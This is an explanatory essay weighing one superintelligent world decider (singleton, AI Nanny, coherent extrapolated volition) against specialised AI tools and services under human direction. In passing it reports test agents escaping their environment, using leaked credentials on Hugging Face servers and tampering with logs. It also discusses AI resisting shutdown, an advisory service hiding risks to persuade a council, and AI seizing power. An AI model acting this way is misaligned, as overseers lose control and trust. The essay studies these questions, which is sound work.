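# One general superintelligence that decides for everyone, or narrow AI tools: what is feasible and what is desirable

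## The terms of the question

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in daily use does tasks for a person who stays in charge. Some writers want a single system, better than any human at almost everything, to settle decisions that people handle badly as a group, such as when to go to war, how fast to cut carbon emissions and which dangerous technologies to allow. Other writers answer that nobody can build such a system, or that the work people want done does not require one, or that it should not rule even if it worked. They would rather develop specialised tools and leave the decisions with people.

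Part of this disagreement arises because "superintelligence" can mean either a very capable program or a program that runs the world. An argument for building the first is easily mistaken for an argument for obeying the second.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent

A narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task. For example, a free chess engine running on a phone can beat the world champion, but it cannot play draughts unless a programmer rebuilds it. "Narrow" refers to the range of tasks, not to how well the system does them. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is still narrow even if it does this far better than biologists.

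A general-purpose system can take on most kinds of intellectual task without being rebuilt for each one. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the current examples. Engineers train such a model on an enormous amount of text, and the same model can then draft a contract, find the fault in a program or explain a blood test. It can also play chess, though a dedicated chess engine will beat it.

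The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established the usual meaning of the word, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess engine does not meet this definition because it exceeds human performance only at chess. A current language model can handle many kinds of tasks, but its performance varies a good deal from one to another.

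Bostrom's definition leaves open whether ruling well is a domain like the others. Anyone can check who won a chess game, but it is less clear what "exceeding human performance" would mean when people disagree about how much growth to give up for cleaner air. The difficulty there may not be a lack of ability.

American government documents now use "superintelligence" in another sense. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they had written "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order applied the new name to the existing legal definition of AI and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft another for Congress. The existing definition, in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system that makes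 "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set. A spam filter and the chess engine would both seem to qualify. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms in use at the State and Energy departments. It also quoted the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, who expects Congress to reserve "SI" for language models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's usage is close to Bostrom's, and the word describes something that anyone might propose as a ruler only in that sense.

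A more basic complaint concerns the word "intelligence" itself. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) uses AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for it, a "suitcase word" that holds reasoning, perception, planning and self-awareness, and argues that such language misleads regulators about what the machines do. This is a strong objection to a rebranding exercise but a weaker one to Bostrom's definition, which compares performance one domain at a time and needs no theory of what goes on inside the machine.

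### Four separate choices

People who talk about "letting AI decide" usually treat four choices as one: breadth, agency, authority and number. Breadth is whether the AI does one task or nearly all of them.

Tools and agents differ in who acts on the system's calculations. The essay *Tools versus agents* sets out Holden Karnofsky's version of the distinction. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would most increase a chosen quantity, given the available data. A tool then reports the best action to its user in readable form, along with its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well, whereas an agent carries out the best action. For example, a route planner shows the driver the quickest road, while a driverless car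 takes it. The code for the calculation can be identical in both cases.

Authority is the power to make the final decision. An adviser's recommendation takes effect only if somebody adopts it, whereas a decider's choice takes effect unless somebody stops it. The difference matters most in collective decisions, which bind a whole group, including the members who disagree. Delegating such a decision means giving a person, a body or a machine the power to make it, which is a bigger step than asking for advice. The American statute covers both advising and deciding, since it lists "recommendations" and "decisions" in the same definition.

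Number is the choice between one system and many. Systems are hard to count because a company can run a single model as a million simultaneous copies. For the question of who rules, the relevant number is how many independent decision-makers there are, and a million copies that all pursue one set of goals may amount to one. Breadth does not determine number. In the engineer K. Eric Drexler's picture of AI services, for instance, many task-specific systems together provide general ability, with no single mind in charge.

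An AI system can be general without having the authority to decide anything. Suppose a finance minister asks a language model to compare three draft budgets. The model draws on tax law, economics and opinion polling, so it is about as general as AI gets. But it has no authority, because the minister can ignore its answer and parliament votes on the budget either way.

A welfare office might use a program to compare claimants' declared income with their tax records. Where the figures differ, the program stops the payment and demands repayment before any official looks at the case. The program can do only this task and cannot explain what a benefit is for. But it makes decisions that the state enforces, and the claimant must accept them or appeal. It hardly counts as an agent, since it applies a fixed rule and forms no plans.

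Whether an AI is narrow or general does not determine whether people or machines are in charge. Someone who favours specialised tools because they want humans to decide has to argue separately that humans should decide.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book sorts advanced AI systems into four types, or "castes". *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, defines three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-term.

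Bostrom and Karnofsky use the name of the fourth type, "tool", differently. Bostrom means a system that was not designed to pursue goals, while Karnofsky means one that reports information and leaves a person to act on it. The welfare program is a tool in Bostrom's sense but not in Karnofsky's. Karnofsky's meaning is more useful when the issue is who decides, and "tool" without further comment is best read that way.

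The types describe how a system behaves, so narrow versions of them already exist. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is the pocket calculator. A commenter on Grace's notes suggested industrial robots as narrow genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as narrow sovereigns.

That last suggestion shows how misleading the word "sovereign" is, since it calls to mind a monarch. As Grace observes, an AI that held down an office job and took over nothing would also be a sovereign in this sense, because it would run its own affairs without waiting for commands. The label means that a system acts on its own, but somebody would still have to grant it the power to bind other people, or it would have to seize that power.

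| | Breadth | Agency | Authority | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Narrow (a calculator) or general | Only answers, though it may be an agent underneath | Adviser | Open |
| Genie | Narrow or general | Agent, one command at a time | The user picks the end, the genie picks the means | Open |
| Sovereign | Narrow or general | Agent with standing goals | Decides its own actions; authority over others is a separate matter | Open |
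| Tool, in Bostrom's sense | Narrow or general | No goals by design | Usually adviser, but the welfare program decides | Open |
| Singleton | Open, and it need not be an AI | Acts, if only through its members | Final decider | One |

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. A genie told to fetch a file has little discretion, but one told to end a civil war has about as much as a sovereign. Bostrom suggests that a genie or a sovereign could describe what it is about to do before doing it. Grace doubts that this would help where it is needed most, because the system has to summarise, and if it misunderstands what people value, it may leave out the detail that would have alarmed them.

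The types also do not rank neatly from safe to dangerous. Bostrom holds that each could more or less imitate the others, so they differ in how people would try to control them but hardly in what they could ultimately do. Even an oracle that works perfectly could be dangerous, because it serves whoever gets to ask the questions.

### The singleton

None of the four types specifies how many such systems there are. Bostrom has a separate concept for that, the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

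A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if no rival were strong enough to thwart it. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be one too. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code as a possible singleton. If its followers give one another preferential treatment and can detect cheats, outsiders have a reason to join, and the code may spread until it governs the whole world. Like a liberal democracy, a singleton can be diverse. A machine singleton might guarantee security and a few other background conditions while remaining almost undetectable in everyday life.

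According to Bostrom, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, for example, each country responds sensibly to what its rivals are doing, but all of them end up poorer and in more danger than if they had stopped together. However, a world with one agency at the top has no neighbours to limit the damage from its errors. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system today, competitors overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and the example of better-run neighbours encourages reform. Bostrom warns that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". He adds that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself to reduce this risk.

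In these terms, the hope for one system that decides for everyone combines a superintelligence, a sovereign and a singleton. The rival programme of specialised tools under human direction takes the opposite option on all four choices: narrow, tool, adviser, many. Many other combinations are possible, so evidence against one of these proposals is not automatically evidence for the other. For example, a superintelligent oracle that advised an elected parliament would be general without ruling, and thousands of general-purpose agents working for different owners would act in the world without forming a singleton.

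### Alignment and corrigibility

Alignment means making an AI system, whether general or narrow, pursue what its makers or users intend. This definition leaves open whose intentions should count when the system's choices affect everyone. One well-known answer is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better.

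Corrigibility is a system's readiness to accept correction, change or shutdown. A corrigible system may still have the wrong goals, but people have a chance to repair it because it accepts shutdown. A system with the right goals might not be corrigible, since it could resist shutdown to keep pursuing them.

### Why the question has become practical

In December 2026 the leading AI models are general-purpose systems, and companies increasingly run them as agents that plan and carry out long pieces of work. These agents have already caused trouble during testing. Sinha describes an evaluation run in which they got past the barriers of their test environment, used leaked credentials to reach the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and tampered with the logs. No state, however, has given an AI system sovereign authority over its laws, budget or army. Politicians now openly debate whether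 anyone should ever do so, or build a system capable of it. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the US government would from then on say "super intelligence", and The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reported that he refused to "stifle growth" of the technology. Sinha quotes him as saying that whoever wins super intelligence "wins". The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI; Trump rejected international control as a "globalist scheme". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a proposal the same week by two progressive members of Congress to ban superintelligence outright. Giella reports that even within the industry, Meta's chief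 AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI.

A single superintelligence that decides for everyone faces three objections. The first is that it cannot be built, because no one system can become superhuman at everything. The second is that it is not needed, because narrower systems can do the work people want done. The third is that it should not decide for everyone, however capable it is. Building a superintelligence would refute the first objection but not the third.

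## The case for a single system that decides for everyone

The main argument for a single decider starts from coordination failure, which keeps countries in an arms race. Climate change and dangerous technologies seem to involve the same problem, which a small invented example can illustrate.

### Ten states and one emission cut

Suppose ten states each choose whether to cut their emissions. Each cut gives each of the ten states a benefit of 1 and takes 3 from the state that makes it. A state that cuts alone ends up with 1 − 3 = −2. If all ten cut, each ends up with 10 − 3 = 7.

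Promises do not help much, because a state always does better by breaking its own. If the other nine cut, the tenth gets 7 by joining them and 9 by holding back. Holding back is worth 2 more whatever the others do, so if all ten states are self-interested, none of them cuts and each gets 0. A smaller group has the same problem. If four states cut together, each gains 1, but any one of them could get 3 by quitting while the other three continue.

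If an authority fines a state 3 for failing to cut, a state that holds back saves 2 but loses 3 to the fine. Every state therefore cuts and gets 7, and none pays the fine. All ten have good reason to agree to such an authority in advance.

The authority in this example needs the power to enforce, but it doesn't need superior intelligence. A clerk with a reliable list of emissions and the means to collect fines could do the job. The example therefore supports some kind of world authority, but it gives no reason to make that authority an AI.

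Advocates find it in the ways real problems are harder than the example. One is verification. Suppose inspectors catch only half the cheats. A fine of 3 then costs a cheat 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 it saves, and cheating pays again. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argues that people are losing the ability to keep watch on dangerous technology and that regulators are too slow to catch up. (Doubling the fine would also work in the example, though not against someone who has already released a plague.)

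A cleverer authority might also find better agreements. Suppose a cut would cost one of the ten states 12 instead of 3. Its cut is worth only 10 to the whole group, so a good treaty exempts it, but then the other nine have a reason to claim that their costs are 12 too. In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra points to the AI Economist, a program that designed taxes for a simulated economy. Its taxes raised productivity and reduced inequality, and it coped with simulated taxpayers who tried to game them. This is encouraging, but real governments have more ways to hide their costs than simulated taxpayers do.

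The system's intelligence might also help it foresee side effects. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) wants the system to search for errors and "future horrors" that people would otherwise regret only after the fact.

An adviser could do most of this work, because finding a good treaty takes intelligence but no power. Whoever has the power to enforce the treaty doesn't need much intelligence. To justify giving one machine both the intelligence and the power, an advocate also has to argue that people would ignore good advice or follow it too late.

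### The other traps

In Bostrom's account of the singleton, a world with many top-level powers may be unable to solve several problems besides arms races. One is a race to colonise space. He cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which rival colonisers use up the resources of the cosmos because none of them can risk going slowly. Another is that one state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the wealth. A singleton already in place could spread the benefits more fairly.

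Bostrom also worries that evolutionary competition rewards whatever survives and multiplies, which may not be what people value. A singleton could change the conditions so that other traits prospered. A treaty among rivals could not easily do that, because each rival is under pressure to compete.

Bostrom also names disadvantages. A world authority may add layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force could be catastrophic if other powers can fight back. It might also last forever if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every challenge from within. Permanence makes all the other risks worse, because a civilisation that has chosen the wrong singleton may never be able to replace it. However, Bostrom thinks that trying to prevent a singleton can also be dangerous in some situations.

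He thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. His evidence is the long growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, and he notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. The trend is real, but it only weakly supports the forecast, because neither body came close to having the powers in his definition. A forecast that one will form also doesn't show that anyone should build it.

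### A nanny for two centuries

Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is a design for such an enforcer. He is concerned about the Singularity, futurists' name for the point when machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee the result. Goertzel thinks nobody can stop technology from advancing or yet knows how to make a Singularity go well, so he would build a limited machine to keep conditions stable while people work on the problem.

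The Nanny would be a general-purpose system that had access to worldwide surveillance and controlled a huge force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing, and it would block any technology that threatened this work. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to governments. Goertzel calls its intelligence only "somewhat above the human level", but he suggests a gap like the one between humans and apes. A gap that large would probably meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

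He compares the Nanny to government, which he also dislikes but thinks people need. He argues that technology will keep advancing, that it lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, and that humans cannot monitor it all. He also argues that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, and that a Nanny is much easier to build than a machine that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.

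The argument depends most on that last premise, which is also the most doubtful. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that is safe and good for people. Goertzel's own list of goals partly supports this objection, because it requires the Nanny to avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. The Nanny would therefore have to work out what billions of people would think of plans they have never heard of.

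Goertzel admits that the Nanny could misread its goals, including its instruction to stay open to the possibility that it has misread them, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. He is more confident that it would not become a tyrant. He argues that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine has no reason to become greedy unless someone builds it that way. This addresses greed, but the Nanny could also hold on to power because it is sure it has understood its instructions.

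Goertzel accepts that installing the Nanny would take something like a world government. Either one party sets it up without asking anyone else, or the most powerful states cooperate far more than they do today. Cooperation faces the problem of the ten states again, and they would now have to agree to give up much more than some emissions. In Goertzel's favour, they would have to agree only once, whereas a treaty needs compliance every year, and he expects leaders to cooperate more readily when they see the danger. A later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that prevents the Singularity for ever, which is hard to reconcile with his view that a permanent restraint on technology would be undesirable.

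### Acting on what humanity would want

A machine that powerful needs a goal. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that it should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, where he guesses it is, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

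The wishes that count are those of all human beings alive at the time. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Neither side would ever agree to use the other's values, but each could accept the advice to include everybody and to allow for the possibility that its own morality is mistaken. He also argues that people have less to fight over if nobody's values get a head start.

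He rejects the alternative of giving the machine a short list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a list of ten would leave most of them out. A machine instructed to keep people from harm, but given no instruction about liberty, might well lock them up.

The extrapolation itself asks what each person would want after four changes:

- **If they knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
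- **If they thought faster.** Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler one.
- **If they were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so the machine does not count killing Steve as part of his volition.
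- **If they had grown up farther together.** Nobody forms opinions alone in a padded cell, so the model has to include people's influence on one another.

The machine would run this process on a model of each person's mind, built in as much detail as the question needed, and keep track of how far to trust the answer. Yudkowsky names three quantities for this. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. Fred would readily agree with his extrapolated wish at short distance but find it incomprehensible at long distance.

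Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the machine looks for coherence, meaning strong and clear agreement among many people without strong opposition, rather than simply counting votes. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine also needs less agreement to stop something than to start it. If distant future selves placed an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons no one today can follow, the machine should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where wishes simply diverge, it leaves the options open. If the extrapolated wishes as a whole are too chaotic to interpret, it should stop and call a programmer or shut down.

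CEV was only a starting procedure, which could be replaced by a constitution, a legislature, another kind of AI or nothing at all, depending on humanity's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky himself preferred a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, with a gradual move to direct voting as people became wiser. For this reason he denied that the plan would hand humanity over to an "external god". He was also revising the plan as he wrote, and the published text includes a note withdrawing the rules about coherence from the starting procedure because they might make a bad first design too hard to change.

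Yudkowsky himself raised one danger of combining so many people's wishes. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to strip the other 20% of their say. He called this "a real possibility", but still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong and that writing them in would amount to taking over the world.

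His possible safeguard was a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But he pointed out that an American from 1800 would be horrified by some of the best features of America in 2000. A judge from today might likewise veto a good future.

### Why Yudkowsky moved it down the list

In 2004 CEV was the plan for the first superintelligence. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in August 2023, Yudkowsky still describes it as the ideal goal for people who are extremely confident that they can align a machine to a complicated target, but he no longer recommends it for a first attempt. A CEV machine would have an open-ended mission, which is harder to make safe than a limited job. The goal is also strangely self-referential, and even a phrase like "know more" involves hidden value judgements that someone would have to teach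 the machine.

If general-purpose AI is 20 years away or less, he suggests first building a "Task AGI", a general system that does one fairly simple task, large enough to remove the immediate danger. People would agree in advance to pursue CEV next. Goertzel similarly puts a limited machine before the more ambitious project, but his machine would supervise the world rather than do one job.

According to the same page, Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in one method of settling conflicts. The method uses bargaining based on people's extrapolated wishes and, if that fails, picks one person at random as dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The random choice is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the rest, who would do slightly better by giving up the whole future in return for a promise of no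 hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the method and added that CEV was probably not a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway.

Yudkowsky invented CEV, the best-known goal for a benevolent ruler, but he rejects it for the first machine. His essay *AGI Ruin*, in a version dated May 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), describes CEV as too complicated to teach on a first try. It rates the main alternative, a corrigible system that accepts correction, as less unworkable than CEV "but still lethally unworkable".

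### Leaving the goals to people and the policies to a machine

Sætra's defence of AI rule is more modest and closer to ordinary politics. It requires neither a world government nor a Singularity. Sætra argues that once a society has decided on its basic values, it ought to adopt the policies that serve them best. He concludes that AI should have the power to find and carry out those policies in any area where it does so better than people. Sætra grants that the AI of 2020 could not do this and says that his argument fails unless some later system can.

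Sætra sets the engineering aside by imagining a society that has found a "magical decision box". People feed it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, without major errors, but nobody can work out how. He then considers five objections to letting the box govern.

One objection is that people need to take part in politics to live well, as Aristotle is usually understood to have said. Sætra replies that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that most citizens now take very little part in politics. A related objection is that nobody will accept a government they have no part in. He answers that everyone would still help choose the society's values, and that this might be easier to join than a debate about tax law. Citizens could also help design the system. He cites WeBuildAI, a project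 in which the people affected helped shape an algorithm for transporting donated food. The resulting algorithm was more efficient, and people thought it fairer.

Sætra thinks it is too broad to say that a machine should never make decisions that affect human wellbeing, since that would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance. To the objection that nobody can understand the machine's reasons, he answers that politicians do not understand their economists' reasoning either, and that people can judge a policy by its results. To the objection that nobody would be accountable when things went wrong, he answers that the makers could be held legally liable, or a human council could supervise the machine.

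Sætra's replies work better for some decisions than for others. Judging by results is reasonable for traffic lights, where a bad setting shows up within days and an engineer can change it. It is much less reassuring for the decision to start a war, where there are few similar cases to learn from and no second attempt. His argument also relies on a cleaner division between values and policies than exists, since whoever decides how much growth to give up for clean air is still making a political choice. He recognizes part of this problem, since he accepts that technical questions are political too.

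His conclusion also holds only if people keep democratic control of the society's values and can supervise the system, step in during a crisis and scale back its use. He notes that many models trained on normal behaviour went wrong during the Covid-19 pandemic. He also admits that a real system would give power to the companies that built it, most of which want to make a profit. He would more readily accept rule by a perfect box of unknown origin than by anything a company might sell. Under these conditions, the machine decides only within limits that people set and can change, so it is far from a sovereign singleton.

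An even weaker conclusion may be enough for many purposes. The philosopher Jason Brennan's "competence principle" holds that it is presumptively unjust to deprive people of life, liberty or property through incompetent decisions. Anyone who accepts it can argue that governments would have a duty to consult a system that had been proved to judge better than politicians, and to do so ethically, though politicians would still make the decisions. There is decent evidence of the limits of human judgment. Philip Tetlock found that political experts grow more confident with expertise but not more accurate, and since the 1950s psychologists have found that simple statistical formulas often predict at least as well as professionals. But this evidence concerns predictions, which can later be checked against outcomes.

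### What people say they want

A fair number of people tell pollsters they like the idea of AI in government. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported on a poll of 2,500 adults in seven European countries, which Spain's IE University carried out that January. A quarter preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions.

In May 2021 the same university published far higher figures from a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries. Researchers asked respondents how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, NBC Washington reported.

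| Where | Result |
|---|---|
| China | 75% in favour |
| Spain | 66% in favour |
| Italy | 59% in favour |
| Estonia | 56% in favour |
| Europe as a whole | 51% in favour |
| Germany | 54% against |
| Netherlands | 56% against |
| United States | 60% against |
| United Kingdom | 69% against |

Younger Europeans were keener, with over 60% of those aged 25 to 34 in favour, while most people over 55 disliked the idea.

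Support probably rose from a quarter to a half more because the questions differed than because people changed their minds. The 2019 question was about AI replacing politicians in making policy, while the 2021 question was about AI taking some of the seats in a parliament. The later question also combined two proposals, and someone who only wanted fewer politicians could have said yes to both. Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers, linked the result to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy". GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. If respondents were divided equally among the countries, each country would have about 250 and a margin of error of around 6 points, so the figures for Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands are hard to distinguish from an even split of opinion.

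Neither survey covered a single system with the final say over everything, but more recent evidence from Britain and Japan comes closer. By late 2025, *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* had reported that people in both countries were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions over to it.

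## The case for specialised tools under human direction

The British and Japanese respondents' preference for AI as a tool resembles a proposal by Karnofsky (2012). In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, he criticised the institute for assuming that any very capable AI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool instead, and that a tool would be much safer.

### A general system that only reports

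Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model. It suggests a route, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings and see another. The program is not rewarded for getting the driver onto a particular road, so it has no incentive to deceive anyone. Karnofsky expected that programmers could build a far more capable system in the same way.

Karnofsky's proposal limits the system's agency and authority, but the system could still be good at nearly everything. He hoped it would be good enough to help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. He also distinguished his tool, which would have no goals to contain, from the oracles people were discussing at the time, which were usually agents confined and made to answer questions.

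*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his answers to several objections. One objection is that a tool needs data, and collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky would give the system a fixed set of data and let it recommend ways of collecting more. People would review each request until experience showed that it was safe to stop. Another objection is that powerful AI will come from a program rewriting its own code, which would turn it into an agent. Karnofsky replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool.

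He was less reassuring about competition. He said that if people build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals, they will also ignore the Institute's safety theories, so the remedy is security measures to stop them. This is a fair answer to the Institute, but it leaves open whether tools can compete with agents, a worry that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops in much more depth.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool's explanations would be as hard to get right as anything an agent does. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation rested on a search through billions of positions. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to tell from the sequence whether it will work. Programmers could make the machine prefer plans that people understand and like, but that would also favour describing its plans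 in whatever way people will like. He also pointed out that most software doesn't ask permission. A tool has to, which makes it slower. A car, for example, adjusts its own fuel mixture, and it would be a worse car if it consulted the driver each time.

### Drexler's AI services

Karnofsky proposed a single general system without the power to act. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needed a single general system. He began with how people make AI, which is through research and development.

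Since the 1960s, writers have imagined an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. They have usually pictured one agent rewriting itself. Drexler points out that AI research consists of many separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and that none of these requires competence at everything. As AI advances, it will gradually automate human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and progress will speed up. No system has to modify itself for this to happen, because a program that searches for better network designs can stay unchanged while developers use its results in their next product.

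Agents are one kind of product in this picture. A city might order delivery robots that plan their own routes, much as it orders buses. But the process that designs and tests the robots doesn't have to be an agent, and the robots don't have to be able to design robots.

No single service in Drexler's model can do everything, but the collection is general because it includes services that develop new ones. When a customer wants something that no existing system does, development services interpret and clarify the request, build a system, test it and keep improving it in use. A large town has general ability in a similar sense, because a resident can get a broken leg set and a roof repaired even if nobody there can do both. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means the same as "general", so anyone who thinks a general agent could do more has either misunderstood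 the model or doubts that it is feasible. This makes his conclusion partly true by definition. The factual dispute is whether separate services can work together as smoothly as one system would.

Drexler's safety argument depends on each service having a bounded task. Many writers, including Bostrom, expect an AI with almost any long-term goal to protect itself and acquire resources, since both would help it reach the goal. A translation service has no such goal, because its task ends once it has translated the text. Translating very well might take deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but the system would use that knowledge only to translate the text it was given. Drexler adds that optimising such a system harder makes it safer, because computation spent on anything other than the task costs money and lowers the system's score.

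That argument is persuasive about distractions that substantially lower a system's score, but less so about minor ones. Training removes only what lowers the score, so a bad habit that barely affects it and never shows up in testing could survive. Drexler's second safeguard, using many separate systems, helps here. People can ask for competing proposals, have other systems search them for flaws, and test a component on its own before using it. He thinks deceptive cooperation among the systems would be fragile if they have different roles and knowledge.

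Each service handles a limited range of tasks, usually with limited agency, but the services together have no such limit on what they can do. Drexler expects people to keep authority, mainly because he thinks they will want to.

### Planning a city's transport

Suppose a city wants a new transport network. One AI service talks to residents and councillors and turns their wishes into measurable aims. Another forecasts where people will travel. A design service generates and simulates thousands of possible networks, and a costing service prices them. A critic from a different company looks for problems, such as a tram line that would flood every winter. Drexler describes much the same structure for engineering design and notes that human engineers already divide the work this way.

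The services might end up with four plans (the figures are invented):

| Plan | Cost | Average commute | Homes demolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trams | £900m | 31 minutes | 120 |
| Express buses | £300m | 36 minutes | 0 |
| New ring road | £700m | 33 minutes | 400 |
| Wider old ring road | £750m | 35 minutes | 450 |

They can rule out widening the old ring road, because the new one is cheaper and faster and destroys fewer homes. Ranking the other three options requires deciding how many minutes of commuting a demolished home is worth, so they send those three to the council.

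The adviser might still push the council towards its preferred plan. Suppose the design service earns 10 points if the council builds the trams and they work well, and nothing if the council chooses something else. With an even chance of approval, its expected score is 5. If hiding the risk of delays raises that chance to 90%, its expected score rises to 9. Drexler would score the plan on how well it would work *if* the council adopted it. The score would then be 10 whatever the chance of approval, so the service would gain nothing by persuading the council. He admits that the market may undo this, because developers who depend on demand will be tempted to produce advice that appeals to the customer.

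Drexler argues that speed pushes people to hand over tactical decisions, as in missile defence and financial trading, but that in strategy the quality of the decision matters more. For example, a program running a city's traffic lights can change them every few seconds without asking anybody, but the council can take months to decide whether to extend the tram line. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest an excellent set of options, and even a leader in a hurry could pick one by instinct.

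The council has less control than the table implies, though, because it saw only three of the thousands of networks the services considered. Whoever chose to measure cost, commuting time and demolished homes, but not noise, has also already influenced the result.

Drexler also prefers many systems to one for global security. He doubts that anyone could define human values in a way most people would accept, or build a single agent that people would trust to act on them. He also thinks that trying to put such an agent in charge would provoke powerful states to stop it first. Instead, he imagines AI security services that watch for physical threats and block them, whoever is behind them. Like Goertzel's Nanny, these services would involve worldwide surveillance and the means to intervene, but they would not have to pursue a general goal of their own, and people would decide the policy. Drexler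 leaves open who would control the services, and he accepts that accelerating research could put one organisation far ahead of the rest.

Drexler doesn't claim that AI services are safe in general. They could help criminals, make addictive products more addictive and make dangerous agents easier to build. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects somebody to build the agents unless others prevent it.

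### One model behind many services

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and AI then developed in a way he had not anticipated. Many readers had taken him to mean that developers would train a separate system for each task. Companies now train one large "foundation model" on a huge range of material and then adapt it to particular jobs, with some further training or just written instructions. The general training accounts for most of the cost.

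As an invented example, suppose training a system for one task from scratch costs $10 billion. A foundation model costs $90 billion, plus $0.1 billion for each task it is adapted to. A company that wants only one service should train it separately. With ten services, the foundation model becomes cheaper, at $91 billion against $100 billion. With a hundred, it costs $100 billion against $1,000 billion.

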